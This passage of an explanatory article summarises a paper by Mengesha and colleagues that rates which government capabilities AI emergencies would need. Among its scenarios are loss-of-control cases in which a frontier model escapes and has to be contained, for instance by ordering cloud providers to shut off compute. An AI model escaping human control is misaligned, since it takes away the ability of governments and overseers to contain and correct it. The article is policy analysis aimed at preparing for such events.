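They judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a response needed and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological scenarios (38 percent) and cyber scenarios (36 percent), because governments could draw on existing public-health and security bodies.

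Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 12 right about 28 percent of the time (0.9^12). This figure is only illustrative, because real failures tend to occur together, but it shows why a country with good testing and incident reports could still fail to contain an escaped model.

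Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules because they help in almost any emergency. They rarely end one, so they did much worse under the "decisive only" rule, where mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios. Containing an AI system's deployment qualified in 32 percent, more than any other capability.

In one scenario, about winning a race to AGI, no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the list of capabilities may be incomplete, or that emergency response is unsuited to such a problem. The second seems plausible, because no shutdown order or hotline would help much if the danger were a rival's lawful success.

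A fuller trial would take a lot of work, because 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities make 1,820 pairs to consider, and up to 9,100 ratings if one person answered everything. Many ratings would remain educated guesses, because no state has ever had to contain an escaped frontier model. The results also depend on the choice of scenarios, and where several fitted the same combination, the team picked the more severe. The method does not cover when a government should use the capabilities it has built.

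Governments could act on two of the paper's recommendations before better ratings exist. They could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check whether their existing contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. Chatham House found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them. Both steps are cheap, but the lead institution for an escaped model would still need a law that lets it order a cloud company to switch off its computers.
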